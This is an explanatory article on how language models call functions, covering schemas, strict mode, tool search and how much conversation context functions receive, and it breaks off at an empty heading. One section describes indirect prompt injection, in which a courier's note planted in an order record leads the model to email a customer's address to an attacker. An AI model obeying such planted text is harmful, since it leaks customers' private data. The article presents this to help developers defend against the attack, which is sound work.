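# How AI systems call named functions with conversation context and arguments, and how to keep untrusted input from controlling the call

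## What happens when an AI system calls a function

Function calling connects a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, to other software. On its own, a model cannot look up an order in a shop's database or send an email, so a developer gives it descriptions of named functions that other software can run. When one of them suits the user's request, the model produces a function call instead of an ordinary reply. The call is a short structured record containing the function's name and its arguments, which are the values to pass to it. A separate program reads the record and runs the function.

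That separate program is the orchestrator. It holds the conversation, sends it to the model, and executes the calls the model proposes. *Function calling using LLMs* (Prakash, 2025) stresses that the model never executes anything and only supplies a data structure that describes the call. When people say an assistant "sent an email", the model produced text and the orchestrator sent the email, using whatever passwords and permissions its owner had given it. Ordinary code can inspect the proposed call and refuse it before it is executed, and most of the protections worth having are applied at this point.

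Many companies say "tool calling" instead. Prakash treats that as the broader term because it also covers features that a model's provider builds in, such as running code. In *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026) describe the technique as standard in commercial APIs (the interfaces through which developers use a company's models) and apply it on a phone. Ten of their fifteen functions, such as turning on the flashlight or taking a screenshot, take no arguments.

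### The call loop

OpenAI's developer guide divides the exchange into five steps:

1. The orchestrator sends the model the user's message, together with descriptions of the functions it may call.
2. The model returns a function call.
3. The orchestrator executes the matching code with the arguments from the call.
4. The orchestrator sends a second request, which adds the function's output to the earlier material.
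5. The model returns a final answer, or proposes further calls, and then the loop goes round again.

Consider a customer-support assistant for an online shop. It has three functions: `get_order(order_id)` looks up an order, `send_email(recipient, body)` sends a message, and `summarise_conversation()` condenses the discussion so far, perhaps for a human colleague who is about to take over. Suppose a customer asks where order A1042 is. The orchestrator's first request carries that question and a declaration of each function. The declaration of `get_order` looks like this in JSON, a plain-text notation that pairs names with values:

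```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Look up one order by its number.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "order_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["order_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The `parameters` block is the schema, the machine-readable description of which arguments the function takes and of what type. The last line switches on strict mode, which forces the model's arguments to fit the schema. The model replies with a function call:

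```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_7",
  "name": "get_order",
  "arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"A1042\"}"
}
```

The orchestrator finds the code for `get_order`, unpacks the arguments (they arrive as one string of JSON, which it has to parse) and queries the shop's database. It then adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
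  "call_id": "call_7",
  "output": "{\"status\": \"shipped\", \"due\": \"12 March\", \"courier_note\": \"Side door.\"}"
}
```

The `call_id` ties the result to the call that produced it. A single reply can contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to write code that assumes it will. After receiving the result, the model tells the customer in plain language that the parcel has shipped and should arrive on 12 March.

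The loop takes time because the model has to run twice. When Rezagholizadeh and Samiee ran their small model on a Google Pixel 8 Pro, one turn took roughly 13 seconds: about nine for the first pass, two for the function and two for the second pass.

The loop doesn't guarantee that the proposed call is sensible. Microsoft, whose documentation describes essentially the same loop, warns that models may hallucinate arguments that aren't in the function's definition. A schema can catch an invented argument, but not a well-formed order number that belongs to the wrong order.

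In a call to `summarise_conversation()`, the `arguments` field holds only an empty pair of braces, so the orchestrator has to supply the text to summarise. The part of the conversation that the orchestrator makes available to a function is the dialogue context. The orchestrator can supply other values in the same way. OpenAI's guide describes a refund in which the application already knows the order number from an earlier menu. It recommends a `submit_refund()` function with no parameters, to which the application's own code passes the number. Values that the orchestrator passes directly, without the model filling them in, are ambient data.

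### Two meanings of "AI function"

Software documentation uses the phrase "AI function" for two different things. In Microsoft's libraries for .NET, its programming platform, an `AIFunction` is a function that a program can describe to an AI service and then invoke. The body is typically ordinary code, such as a database query, and the AI requests the call. Microsoft's reference lists separate object types for the model's request (`FunctionCallContent`) and the function's result (`FunctionResultContent`).

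Strands Agents' *AI Functions*, the documentation of a Python library, uses the term "AI function" for a function that a language model carries out. The developer writes the function's body in natural language. In the library's main example, `summarize_meeting` takes a transcript and returns a list of attendees, a summary of fewer than 50 words and a list of action items. An ordinary program can call it like any other function. Databricks' *Transform unstructured data using AI Functions* uses the term similarly, for built-in functions that apply language models to stored data. An analyst can run these from a database query, without a model proposing the call.

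A single function can fit both meanings, since Strands Agents also lets an AI agent use such a function as a tool. For example, when a model proposes a call to the support assistant's `summarise_conversation()`, the orchestrator executes it by sending the conversation and a prompt to a model, possibly the same one. Here, "AI function" means any named operation that an AI application can call through this interface, whatever does the work inside, and "prompt function" means an AI function whose body is a prompt to a language model. Of the shop's three AI functions, only `summarise_conversation()` is a prompt function. An AI function's code may also run on another company's server, which the application can reach through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools.

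`get_order` copies a courier's note from a database as a string of characters, but a prompt function processes the note as language, so a sentence in the note can change what the function does.

### From slots to arguments

Systems turned sentences into structured requests long before they used language models to do it. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the idea to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning system built on frames. A frame resembles a form for one kind of task, with slots for details such as the city of departure and the date. Early commercial systems of this type asked questions until every slot was full, queried a database and reported the answer. From "Wake me tomorrow at 6", such a system would extract an intent, setting an alarm, and a value for the time slot. The design dominated the industry for over 30 years, and around 2010 it reached phones in assistants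 like Apple's Siri. *Spoken Function Calling* (2026) matches the intent to the function's name and the slots to its parameter values. *Large Language Models as Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracker through Function Calling* (2024) had already done something similar, treating each subject area of a conversation as a function. The larger change is in how a system is given a new task. Most slot-filling systems learned from sentences labelled with the right intent and slots, whereas a developer can describe a new function to a language model in the request itself.

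OpenAI released function calling to developers on 13 June 2023. Its announcement, *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to detect when a request needed a function and to respond with JSON that fitted the function's description. One of its examples was an email function with a recipient and a body. Willison (2023) wrote the same day that the developer's code executes the function and passes the results back, which is still how it works.

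Developers quickly found that a function may need more than the model's arguments. In *How do you pass a context object to a function call?*, a question posted on the code-hosting site GitHub in July 2023, wizd (2023) wanted a function that saved a contact to receive an object describing the current session, along with the name and phone number, but doubted that the model needed information about that object. wizd settled on letting the function get the session from the program around it. An early proposal on a developer forum suggested that some functions take the dialogue context as a special argument, because they might need to hold their own exchange with an AI system, perhaps in a copy of the conversation. It also suggested that functions return guidance as well as results, for instance that a 3D design program cannot move an object until somebody selects one.

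### Untrusted input and what to measure

In its June 2023 announcement, OpenAI warned developers about a proof-of-concept exploit in which text from a tool's output led a model to perform unintended actions. It advised them to rely on trusted tools and to have the user confirm any step with real-world effects, such as sending an email.

This text is untrusted input, meaning content from somebody who has no right to direct the assistant. Examples include web pages, incoming emails and, if the courier can type anything into it, the `courier_note` field in the order record above. Untrusted input matters because the model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's question and the courier's note as one stream of text. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, argues that this is a property of the interface and not a bug in a particular model, since nothing in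 the architecture distinguishes a legitimate instruction from a sentence that happens to be in the data.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting an instruction in content that the system will read, and the model follows it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with direct prompt injection, in which the malicious instruction is in the user's own prompt, and attributes the failure to the model treating data as guidance when it should have used it only as evidence. Suppose the courier's note told support staff to email the customer's address to a claims office. The model might then propose a `send_email` call with the attacker's email address as the recipient, and an orchestrator that executes every call it receives would send the email. The attack is dangerous because the attacker only has to place text where the system will read it, without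 access to the model, the orchestrator or the customer's account.

Untrusted text can influence a call without causing harm, however. If the customer asks for the delivery details by email, the courier's note belongs in the body of that email. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a web page summarised and sent to a boss. The page may determine the body of the message but must not determine the recipient. The paper calls the recipient an authority-bearing argument, one whose value decides whom or what a call reaches, or what it executes. Other examples are web addresses, file paths, shell commands and database queries. Treating these arguments separately lets a check be strict about the recipient while still allowing the assistant to use what it has read.

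The `order_id` argument is less clear-cut. It selects whose record the function opens, though it looks like a harmless reference number, and a customer could type in somebody else's. Shaw's threat model excludes such cases by assuming an honest user. A shop that deals with the public can hardly make that assumption, so for it `order_id` bears authority too.

A defence that looks sensible may stop few attacks, so its effect needs to be measured. One measure is attack success rate, the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker's goal is carried out. Researchers count it differently. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) counts the fraction of adversarial prompts in which the model follows the planted instruction. Shaw counts an attack as successful if some executed call meets a condition set for that task, which covers the call's arguments as well as its name.

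The measured success rate of attacks depends heavily on whether a test checks the call's arguments. If a customer has asked for an email and an attacker wants one sent elsewhere, a test that looks only for a call to `send_email` will record the assistant as compromised even when it sends only the customer's email. Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attack runs both ways and found a success rate of 21.7% when judging by the function's name alone, compared with 1.2% when judging by the arguments. The name-only test had misclassified 53 of the runs.

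Benign task success is the share of ordinary, unattacked tasks that an assistant still completes with a defence in place. It matters because an assistant that refuses to send any email would resist every email attack but be useless to the shop. According to Shaw, AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated email, banking and travel tasks, scores security and competence together. It also measures the share of legitimate tasks that the assistant completes during an attack. *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark of 40 tasks in areas such as debugging and file management, likewise reports task success with and without an attack for 18 models.

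## Writing a function's name, description and parameters

A developer shapes every call the model can propose by writing the function declarations before any conversation starts. The model receives only the few lines of JSON that describe `get_order`, not the code behind it. OpenAI inserts those lines into the system message, the instructions at the start of the model's input, in a syntax the model was trained on. A declaration is therefore partly a specification that software can enforce and partly prose. A loose schema lets through calls that make no sense, and vague prose can lead the model to propose a well-formed call to the wrong function.

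### Name and description

*Tools*, the Model Context Protocol standard's page on functions, recommends names of 1 to 128 characters, using only unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. Names should be unique within a server, but an application connected to two servers can still end up with two functions called `search`. OpenAI addresses this with namespaces, which are labelled groups of functions such as `crm` (customer records) or `billing`. They help most when similar functions serve different systems. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a page in the Claude documentation, suggests prefixes such as `github_` and `slack_` for much the same purpose.

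OpenAI advises developers to use the description to state the function's purpose, the format of each parameter and what the output represents, and to explain in the system message when to use the function and when not to. It also proposes an "intern test", in which developers consider whether a new intern could use the function correctly given only what the model receives. If the intern would have questions, developers should add the answers to the prompt.

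The declaration of `get_order` shown earlier would fail this test. "Look up one order by its number" leaves an intern wondering what an order number looks like and what comes back. A better version would be:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Look up one order. Use for questions about delivery or status. Returns the status, the due date and a note typed by the courier.",
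  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The letter A and four digits, e.g. A1042.",
        "pattern": "^A[0-9]{4}$"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The `pattern` line is a regular expression, a compact notation for the form a string must take.

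Describing a function's output can greatly improve a model's success rate. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, gave three openly available models 119 tasks in a simulated business. The models wrote short scripts that called the functions, and each function came with a handwritten note on the structure of its result. When Rai removed the notes, the success rate fell from 89.1% to 66.4% for one model and from 55.5% to 16.0% for another. The rate for the third, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed. Scripts probably exaggerate the effect, because the model has to write code that uses a function's result before seeing it, whereas in the ordinary call loop it sees each result before making the next call.

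Poor documentation also makes agents spend more than they need to. *SPRING-5* (2026) found that an accurate specification removed 97.3% to 99.8% of the extra cost, whether the model had one, five or ten functions available. A loop for repairing the documentation removed only 5.9% to 18.5%, so someone who knows what the function does should write its description.

When a developer connects a model to another company's server, the server's function descriptions enter the model's input like any other text, even if they are malicious.

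### Parameter types and optional fields

A parameter's type can be as broad as "any string" or as narrow as a choice between two words. OpenAI advises developers to use these types to "make invalid states unrepresentable". Its example of a bad design is `toggle_light(on: bool, off: bool)`, which allows calls where both parameters are true or both are false. Replacing them with a single parameter, `state`, prevents this if its type is an enum (a fixed list of permitted values) containing only `"on"` and `"off"`. Every call that fits the schema then has a clear meaning, and the function's code doesn't have to handle contradictions.

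The same reasoning applies to the shop's `send_email(recipient, body)`. If `recipient` is a string in email format, the schema accepts any email address, including an attacker's. If the assistant only needs to write to the customer or the warehouse, the developer can make `recipient` an enum with the values `customer` and `warehouse` and have the orchestrator look up the address. A planted instruction then can't make the function send to any other address, though the model may still pick the wrong recipient and the body is still free text.

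These declarations use JSON Schema, in which a field is normally optional unless it appears in the `required` list. OpenAI's strict mode requires every field to be in that list, so the developer makes a field optional by allowing its value to be null. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives an example that leaves a temperature unit out of the list, so a declaration written for one provider may need changes for another.

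Allowing null also lets the model leave a value unspecified, provided that the description explains what null means and the code handles it. In a strict call, the model has to fill in every required field. If the customer never mentioned an order number and the field accepts only strings, the model can ask for the number instead of calling the function, but if it makes the call, it has to invent one. A developer can also force the model to call a particular function, in which case it can't ask first.

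### When a function should take no arguments

OpenAI's refund function, mentioned earlier, takes no arguments because the program already holds the order number, and the company advises against asking the model for such values. If the shop added a refund function without following this advice, the declaration might have these parameters:

```json
"name": "submit_refund",
"parameters": {
  "type": "object",
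  "properties": { "order_id": { "type": "string" } },
  "required": ["order_id"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

To fill in `order_id`, the model has to copy the number out of the conversation. It might swap two digits, pick up a different order the customer mentioned earlier, or take a number from the courier's note. The reworked declaration drops the parameter:

```json
"name": "submit_refund",
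"parameters": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {},
  "required": [],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The order number is now ambient data, so a planted instruction could not redirect the refund to another order. It might still trigger a refund that nobody wanted, because the model determines whether and when to request one.

A bare `{"type": "object"}` schema accepts an object with any properties, and Microsoft warns that models sometimes invent arguments. The Model Context Protocol therefore recommends setting `additionalProperties` to false for functions without parameters.

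The reworked function works only if the program has a record of which order the customer means. If a customer with two parcels types "refund the blue one" without selecting an order from a menu, there is no such record. The shop could then show the menu, or it could keep the `order_id` parameter and have its code check that the order belongs to the customer. Keeping the parameter is more convenient for the customer but leaves the model to work out which parcel is blue.

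OpenAI recommends moving routine sequences into code as well. If the shop always emails a confirmation after a refund, the code of `submit_refund()` can send it. The model then has one fewer call to propose and doesn't choose the email's recipient.

### How strict mode works

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. This process doesn't guarantee that the output is valid JSON or that it fits a particular schema. In Anthropic's example, a booking function needs a whole number of passengers, but the model might supply `"two"` or `"2"` instead of `2`.

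Strict mode prevents this by restricting the choice of tokens, a technique known as constrained decoding. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. The service converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings are valid.
2. Before each new token, it works out which tokens could come next, given the rules and the text so far.
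3. It masks all the others, which in effect lowers their probability to zero.
4. It picks from the tokens that remain, and repeats the process until the arguments are complete.

The permitted tokens change as the text grows. An opening brace is valid at the start of the arguments, but not halfway through the name `order_id`. OpenAI chose a context-free grammar over simpler methods because such a grammar can describe structures nested to any depth.

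In OpenAI's tests on complex schemas, a 2023 version of GPT-4 produced matching output less than 40% of the time. Training a newer model to understand schemas raised this to 93%, and adding constrained decoding, which masks tokens that would violate the schema, raised it to 100%.

The values can still be wrong. Consider a weather function with a `unit` parameter that accepts only `"celsius"` or `"fahrenheit"`, and suppose the model would prefer a unit that isn't on the list. Treating each word as one token for simplicity, the service discards the forbidden values and divides each remaining probability by their total, 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4:

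| Value | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| kelvin | 0.5 | 0 |
| celsius | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 |
| fahrenheit | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 |
| anything else | 0.1 | 0 |

The call is now certain to be valid in form, but also wrong if the user asked for kelvin. Without strict mode, the model would probably have written `"kelvin"`, the orchestrator's own check would have rejected it, and the assistant could have explained that it doesn't offer that unit. Masking replaces a visible error with a plausible value that no schema check can catch. The developer could avoid this by adding kelvin to the list, or by allowing null for requests the function can't serve.

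### Requirements and limits of strict mode

OpenAI's two main requirements are that every object in the schema sets `additionalProperties` to false and that every field appears in the required list. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* also sets size limits, including 5,000 properties, ten levels of nesting and 1,000 enum values per schema. It supports patterns, number ranges and formats such as dates and email addresses, except for models that a customer has fine-tuned (trained further).

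Developers should set `strict` explicitly. If they set it to true and the schema breaks the rules, OpenAI rejects the request with an error. If they leave it out, OpenAI's Responses API tries to convert the schema and falls back to best-effort calling when it can't. The only sign of this fallback is `strict: false` in the response. Chat Completions, an older interface, is non-strict by default.

Even with a valid schema, the arguments may be missing or incomplete because the model may refuse a request it treats as unsafe or reach its output limit in the middle of a call. The orchestrator has to check for both before using the arguments. Strict mode also doesn't check whether anyone authorised the call.

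Building the grammar for a new schema delays its first use. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that this first use can take up to about 90 seconds, after which it keeps the grammar for 24 hours. OpenAI's 2024 announcement gave under ten seconds for typical schemas and up to a minute for complex ones, and its function-calling guide now mentions the delay only for fine-tuned models. The delay is one reason to solve the two-parcel problem with an ordinary string and an ownership check in code, rather than an enum that lists the customer's own orders. With the enum, the schema would be new for almost every customer, so on a service with slow compilation each of them would wait. The enum could also contain private data. Anthropic caches compiled schemas separately from messages, with weaker protection for health data, and tells developers to keep such data out of enum values, so a clinic shouldn't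 list a patient's prescriptions in one.

Some evidence suggests that rigid formats make models worse at choosing tools. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) replaced structured calls with a plain list in which the model wrote YES or NO beside each tool, and accuracy rose from 69.1% to 87.5%. The method also moved the choice of tool into a separate model step, so the format may not account for the whole gain. A YES or NO can't supply arguments such as an order number, so for functions that take arguments, particularly ones that change something, the case for strict mode still looks much stronger than the case against it.

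### How many functions to offer

Declarations take up space in every request. If a company has 60 functions and each declaration takes 150 tokens, the declarations add 9,000 tokens to each request. A simple lookup needs two requests, so its declarations take 18,000 tokens. Providers bill these as input, though they may charge less for text cached from an earlier request. Real declarations can be larger. Anthropic says those for a typical set-up with five servers, including GitHub and Slack, take about 55,000 tokens.

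A long list of functions can also make it harder for the model to choose. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 at the start of a turn but calls this "just a soft suggestion". Anthropic says Claude's choices get worse once there are 30 to 50 functions.

Published measurements don't agree on any such threshold. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested three small models and found that each lost roughly ten percentage points when the list grew from 10 to 100 tools. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, fell 10.2 points from 98.4%. In *ToolDreamer* (2025), however, GPT-4.1 performed consistently from 10 tools to 128, the most its provider allowed. The extra tools in that test were random and irrelevant to the request, which may have made them easy to ignore. A real company is more likely to have several functions that look alike.

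In *ToolBottleneckBench*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used harder distractors, which differed from the right function in one detail, such as the region. They ran 21 combinations of model and settings on the same office tasks, first with 8 functions visible and then with 128. Success fell by 12.3 points on average, even though the test software removed the distractors after the model's first correct choice. When the software left them in place, success fell by 17.5 points.

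Most of this loss came from the test's limit of 1,024 tokens per reply, not from models confusing one function with another. For many models, the limit included their reasoning, and with 128 functions to consider, some ran out of tokens before proposing any call. When Xu and colleagues raised the limit sixteenfold for the six combinations that ran out most often, their average loss shrank from 43.7 points to 2.7. The scores of the eight combinations that never ran out had barely changed under the original limit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was an exception, losing 18.1 points although it almost never reached the limit.

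A developer whose assistant fails with a long list of functions should therefore check the output limit before concluding that the list is the cause. If the model does choose the wrong functions, training can help. In *TimeART* (2026), an untrained Qwen3 8B's score on questions about time series fell from 43.48 with 5 tools to 40.31 with 21, while the score of a model trained to use the tools rose from 48.50 to 57.05. Choosing the right function also seems to be the main difficulty in very large collections. *JTPRO* (2026) found that performance fell between 500 and 1,000 tools mainly because models picked the wrong tool, and that they still filled in the arguments well when they picked the right one.

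Given these results, 20 functions is a reasonable starting point, but the right number depends on how similar the functions are, which model is used and how much it can reason. OpenAI itself advises developers to test different numbers.

### Tool search

A developer with hundreds of functions can keep most declarations out of the model's input until they're needed. With tool search, the developer marks functions as deferred, and the model searches for them during the conversation. Anthropic's version returns up to five matches by default and adds their full declarations to the input. Anthropic reports that this typically cuts the tokens used for declarations by more than 85%, and recommends keeping the three to five most-used functions loaded from the start. For the company with 60 functions, five permanent declarations and five found by search would take 10 × 150 = 1,500 tokens instead of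 9,000, plus a little for the search.

The saving depends on how the developer groups the functions. According to OpenAI's *Tool search*, if a function is deferred on its own, the model still receives its name and description, so only the schema is saved. For a namespace, the model receives only the group's name and description until it loads the contents. OpenAI therefore recommends namespaces, with fewer than ten functions in each. The search can run on OpenAI's servers or in the developer's own program, which is useful when different customers have access to different functions.

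Shorter tool lists can help the model choose the right tool as well as lower the cost. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) varied the list's length by how clearly the search results pointed to one tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1% of the time with these lists, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five tools. The difference was larger when the right tool was on the list but not at the top, at 76.8% compared with 60.9%.

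But search adds a step, and if it misses the right function, the model can't call it. Xu and colleagues searched a catalogue of 2,048 functions for a shortlist of 16. Matching words across the whole catalogue put all the required functions on the shortlist for only 19.4% of tasks. Choosing the relevant service first and then searching within it raised this to 77.8%, which still left more than a fifth of the tasks impossible to complete.

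Anthropic suggests tool search for applications with ten or more tools, or with declarations of more than 10,000 tokens. The support assistant has only a handful of functions, so it can load them all. A developer who uses tool search has to write descriptions for the search engine as well as for the model. Customers ask where their parcel is, so a search may not find `get_order` if its description mentions only "fulfilment status". Anthropic recommends including the words that users would use.

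## Deciding how much of the conversation the function receives

`get_order` needs only an order number, but some functions need context from the conversation between the customer and the assistant. Suppose the shop adds `assess_refund`, a prompt function that judges whether a complaint qualifies for a refund. A customer writes that order A1042 never arrived, then finds the parcel behind a bin and writes that the kettle inside is cracked. If the function receives only the first message, it will assess the wrong complaint. If it receives the whole conversation, it also gets the customer's address and whatever the courier typed into the delivery note.

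### Three channels into a function

Information can reach an AI function in three ways:

- The model fills in arguments, such as the reason for a refund.
- The program supplies ambient data, such as the account number of the customer who is logged in.
- The orchestrator passes on some or all of the conversation, which is the dialogue context.

Keeping these channels apart matters because a developer can't trust them equally. A planted instruction can affect the model's arguments but, as with the order number in `submit_refund()`, it can't change an account number that the program took from the customer's login. The conversation mixes trusted and untrusted text. Ambient data is only as reliable as its source, so a courier's note that the program copied into it would still be untrusted.

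OpenAI's *Context Management*, a guide in its Agents SDK documentation, distinguishes "local context", which the application's code can read, from the conversation, which is all the model can read. In the guide's example, a function that looks up a user's age takes no arguments and gets the user's name from local context. The function's result includes that name and enters the conversation, so a function can reveal local context to the model by returning it.

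Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has a similar mechanism. According to Google's *Function tools*, a developer adds a parameter of type `ToolContext` to the function, and the ADK fills it in and hides it from the model. The function can use it to read a user ID from the session, for example.

### How Microsoft's AIFunction separates them

In Microsoft's .NET library, the program passes an `AIFunctionArguments` object to an `AIFunction` when it invokes it. The object has three parts:

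| Part | What it holds | Who normally supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary of named arguments | Values such as `reason` | The model |
| `Context` | Any extra values the function needs | The program |
| `Services` | Access to shared components, such as a database connection | The program |

`Context` has no fixed format. A comment in the source file, *AIFunctionArguments.cs*, leaves its meaning to whoever writes the function.

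Suppose the shop's refund function also records a reason, which the model writes. In C#, it could look like this:

```csharp
string SubmitRefund(string reason, AIFunctionArguments args)
{
    string orderId = (string)args.Context["order_id"];
    return RefundOrder(orderId, reason);
}
```

The program would invoke it with the model's arguments and its own order number:

```csharp
await submitRefund.InvokeAsync(new AIFunctionArguments(modelArguments)
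{
    Context = new Dictionary<object, object?> { ["order_id"] = "A1042" }
});
```

The library generates the function's schema from its parameters, but Microsoft's *AIFunctionFactory.Create Method* lists three types that it leaves out: `AIFunctionArguments`, `IServiceProvider` (the type of `Services`) and `CancellationToken`, a signal for stopping a call midway. The schema for `SubmitRefund` therefore contains only `reason`. An ordinary `orderId` parameter would have appeared in the schema for the model to fill in, because by default the library doesn't take parameter values from `Context`. The developer can set `ConfigureParameterBinding` to change where each value comes from and whether the parameter appears in the schema.

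Writing `args["order_id"]` instead of `args.Context["order_id"]` in this code would undo the protection, because it reads from the model's dictionary rather than the program's value. If the model invented an argument with that name and nothing had rejected it, the function would refund whichever order the model chose. Microsoft tells developers to treat the dictionary's contents as "unvalidated and untrusted". It suggests storing trusted data in the object that the function belongs to, or fetching it through `Services`.

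The function gets access to the conversation separately. Microsoft's `FunctionInvokingChatClient`, a ready-made component that runs the call loop, has a property called `CurrentContext`. Microsoft explains that a running function can use this property to read the current arguments, all the input messages and the request's options. The options can also hold ambient data. In Microsoft's example, a weather function with no parameters reads its location and units from them.

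`summarise_conversation()` can therefore have an empty schema and still get every message. But any other function that runs inside this component can do the same, so a reviewer can't tell from a function's schema whether it reads the conversation and has to check the code.

### Five policies for sharing the conversation

A developer can give a function no context, a written brief, selected messages, the full transcript or a forked copy of the conversation. For `assess_refund`, these choices have the following effects:

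| Policy | What the function can get wrong | Private data it receives | Hostile text it inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | It doesn't know what the complaint is | None from the conversation | None from the conversation |
| Written brief | It repeats any error or omission in the brief | Whatever the brief mentions | Anything planted that the model copied or obeyed while writing |
| Selected messages | It misses a correction in a message that the selection left out | Everything in those messages | Any planted text in those messages |
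| Full transcript | It may rely on an outdated statement or irrelevant detail | The whole conversation | All planted text in the conversation |
| Forked copy | It may do the same, or carry on with the earlier task | The whole conversation and the original agent's instructions | All planted text, possibly with the original agent's permissions |

No context is enough when the arguments and ambient data fully specify the job, as they do for `get_order`.

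A brief is useful only if its writer knows what the function needs. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, recommends stating the exact question, the permitted sources and actions, the format of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. A brief for `assess_refund` might read:

> Does order A1042 qualify for a refund? The customer first reported it missing but has since found it and says the kettle is cracked. Use only the shop's refund policy. Do not issue a refund. Answer yes, no or unclear, and name the rule that applies. If the policy requires a photo and there isn't one, answer "unclear".

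This omits the customer's address and the courier's note, but it may still be unsafe. The model had read the note when it wrote this, so an instruction planted in the note could have changed what it wrote.

Selecting messages preserves the customer's exact words, but a simple selection rule can remove too much or too little. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes a ready-made filter that strips function calls from the history. In the shop's case, the filter would remove the courier's note along with the order's status. If the receiving agent looked up the order again, the note would come back. The filter would also leave in any copy of the note that the assistant had already quoted to the customer.

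A full transcript and a forked copy can contain the same messages. A function that receives a full transcript has its own instructions and treats the conversation as material to work on. A fork is a second copy of the agent that continues independently from the same point. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) shows that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, creates a fork by taking a snapshot of the parent agent's history and starting the child from it. If the customer corrects a mistake after the snapshot, the child won't receive the correction unless the orchestrator forwards it.

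Forks can also spread an attack. *When Child Inherits* (2026) points out that if every agent passes a full copy of its context to the agents it starts, text planted in the first agent's context will reach all of its descendants, even if they don't need any of it for their own tasks.

### Which policy is the default

Developers often expose one agent to another as a function, and the three main frameworks treat the conversation in much the same way when they do:

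| Framework | How a developer exposes the agent | What the inner agent receives by default |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | `AsAIFunction()` in C#, `as_tool()` in Python | The input in the function call |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | `as_tool()` | One string, called `input` |
| Google ADK | `AgentTool` | A focused prompt, without the history |

All three defaults amount to a written brief. Microsoft's *Agents as tools* states that the inner agent doesn't automatically inherit the outer agent's conversation, and that the outer agent gets back only the final response. In its example, the user asks for a flight to Paris and an expense claim, and the travel agent receives only "Book a flight to Paris". Microsoft adds that developers can rename the argument and describe what belongs in it. They can use that description to tell the outer model how to write a good brief.

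With OpenAI's version, a developer can replace the single string with a structured schema or supply code that builds the inner agent's input. CloudWeGo's *Agent Collaboration* describes a framework that also passes only the model's arguments by default but has a setting for sending the full history. Strands Agents' *Agents as Tools* describes inner agents that don't retain their own earlier exchanges between calls unless the developer chooses otherwise.

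These defaults don't suit `summarise_conversation()`. If the shop built it as an agent and exposed it with the standard settings, it would receive only what the outer model wrote in the argument. The outer model would have to retype a long conversation to pass it on, which would be slow and could introduce errors. The orchestrator should supply the transcript instead.

An inner agent with a separate conversation can still have access to the outer agent's data. In the Agents SDK, the two share the application's local context by default, so the inner agent's functions could read the customer's account details even if they aren't in the brief.

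The defaults differ when an agent hands over the conversation instead of calling another agent for help. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends a handoff when a specialist should write the next reply to the user, and an agent exposed as a function when the main agent should stay in charge. The model requests a handoff with a function call such as `transfer_to_refund_agent`, whose arguments might give a reason and a priority. According to OpenAI, the new agent still receives the entire conversation unless the developer filters it. OpenAI's reference for the Python version describes an optional setting that combines the earlier transcript into a single message.

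Google's ADK also passes on the full context by default when control moves to another agent (Lin, 2025, *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production*). Setting `include_contents` to `none` should leave the new agent with only the prompt the developer builds for it. When the ADK passes on the history, it may relabel the first agent's messages as background, because otherwise the new agent could treat that agent's messages and actions as its own.

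A setting like this may not remove everything a developer expects. In a forum post, *Is there a configuration to prevent ADK from sending previous agent output*, a user reported that `none` removed the initial user message but still passed on the previous agent's entire output. The user ran agents in a fixed sequence, so the problem may not affect other arrangements. Developers can check by logging the exact input the second model receives.

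### What sharing costs

When a support conversation has reached 20,000 tokens, for example, five calls to prompt functions use 100,000 input tokens if each includes the full transcript. If each call includes a 300-token brief instead, the five use 1,500, or 98.5% less. The functions' own instructions add the same amount in both cases. The outer model also has to write the briefs, which takes 1,500 output tokens. Providers usually charge more for output than input, but the briefs would still be far cheaper.

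The number of input tokens rises further if functions call one another. If each of the five passed the transcript to one more prompt function, the total would be 200,000. Lin calls this pattern a "context explosion".

Caching can reduce the difference. When several requests begin with identical text, a provider can reuse the computation for that text, so Lin recommends putting the text that stays the same first and the text that changes last. Five functions could share a cached transcript only if it came before their individual instructions. A fork suits caching because it starts with the same text as its parent. But caching doesn't reduce the amount of private data or hostile text that the function receives.

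### Experiments comparing briefs with full context

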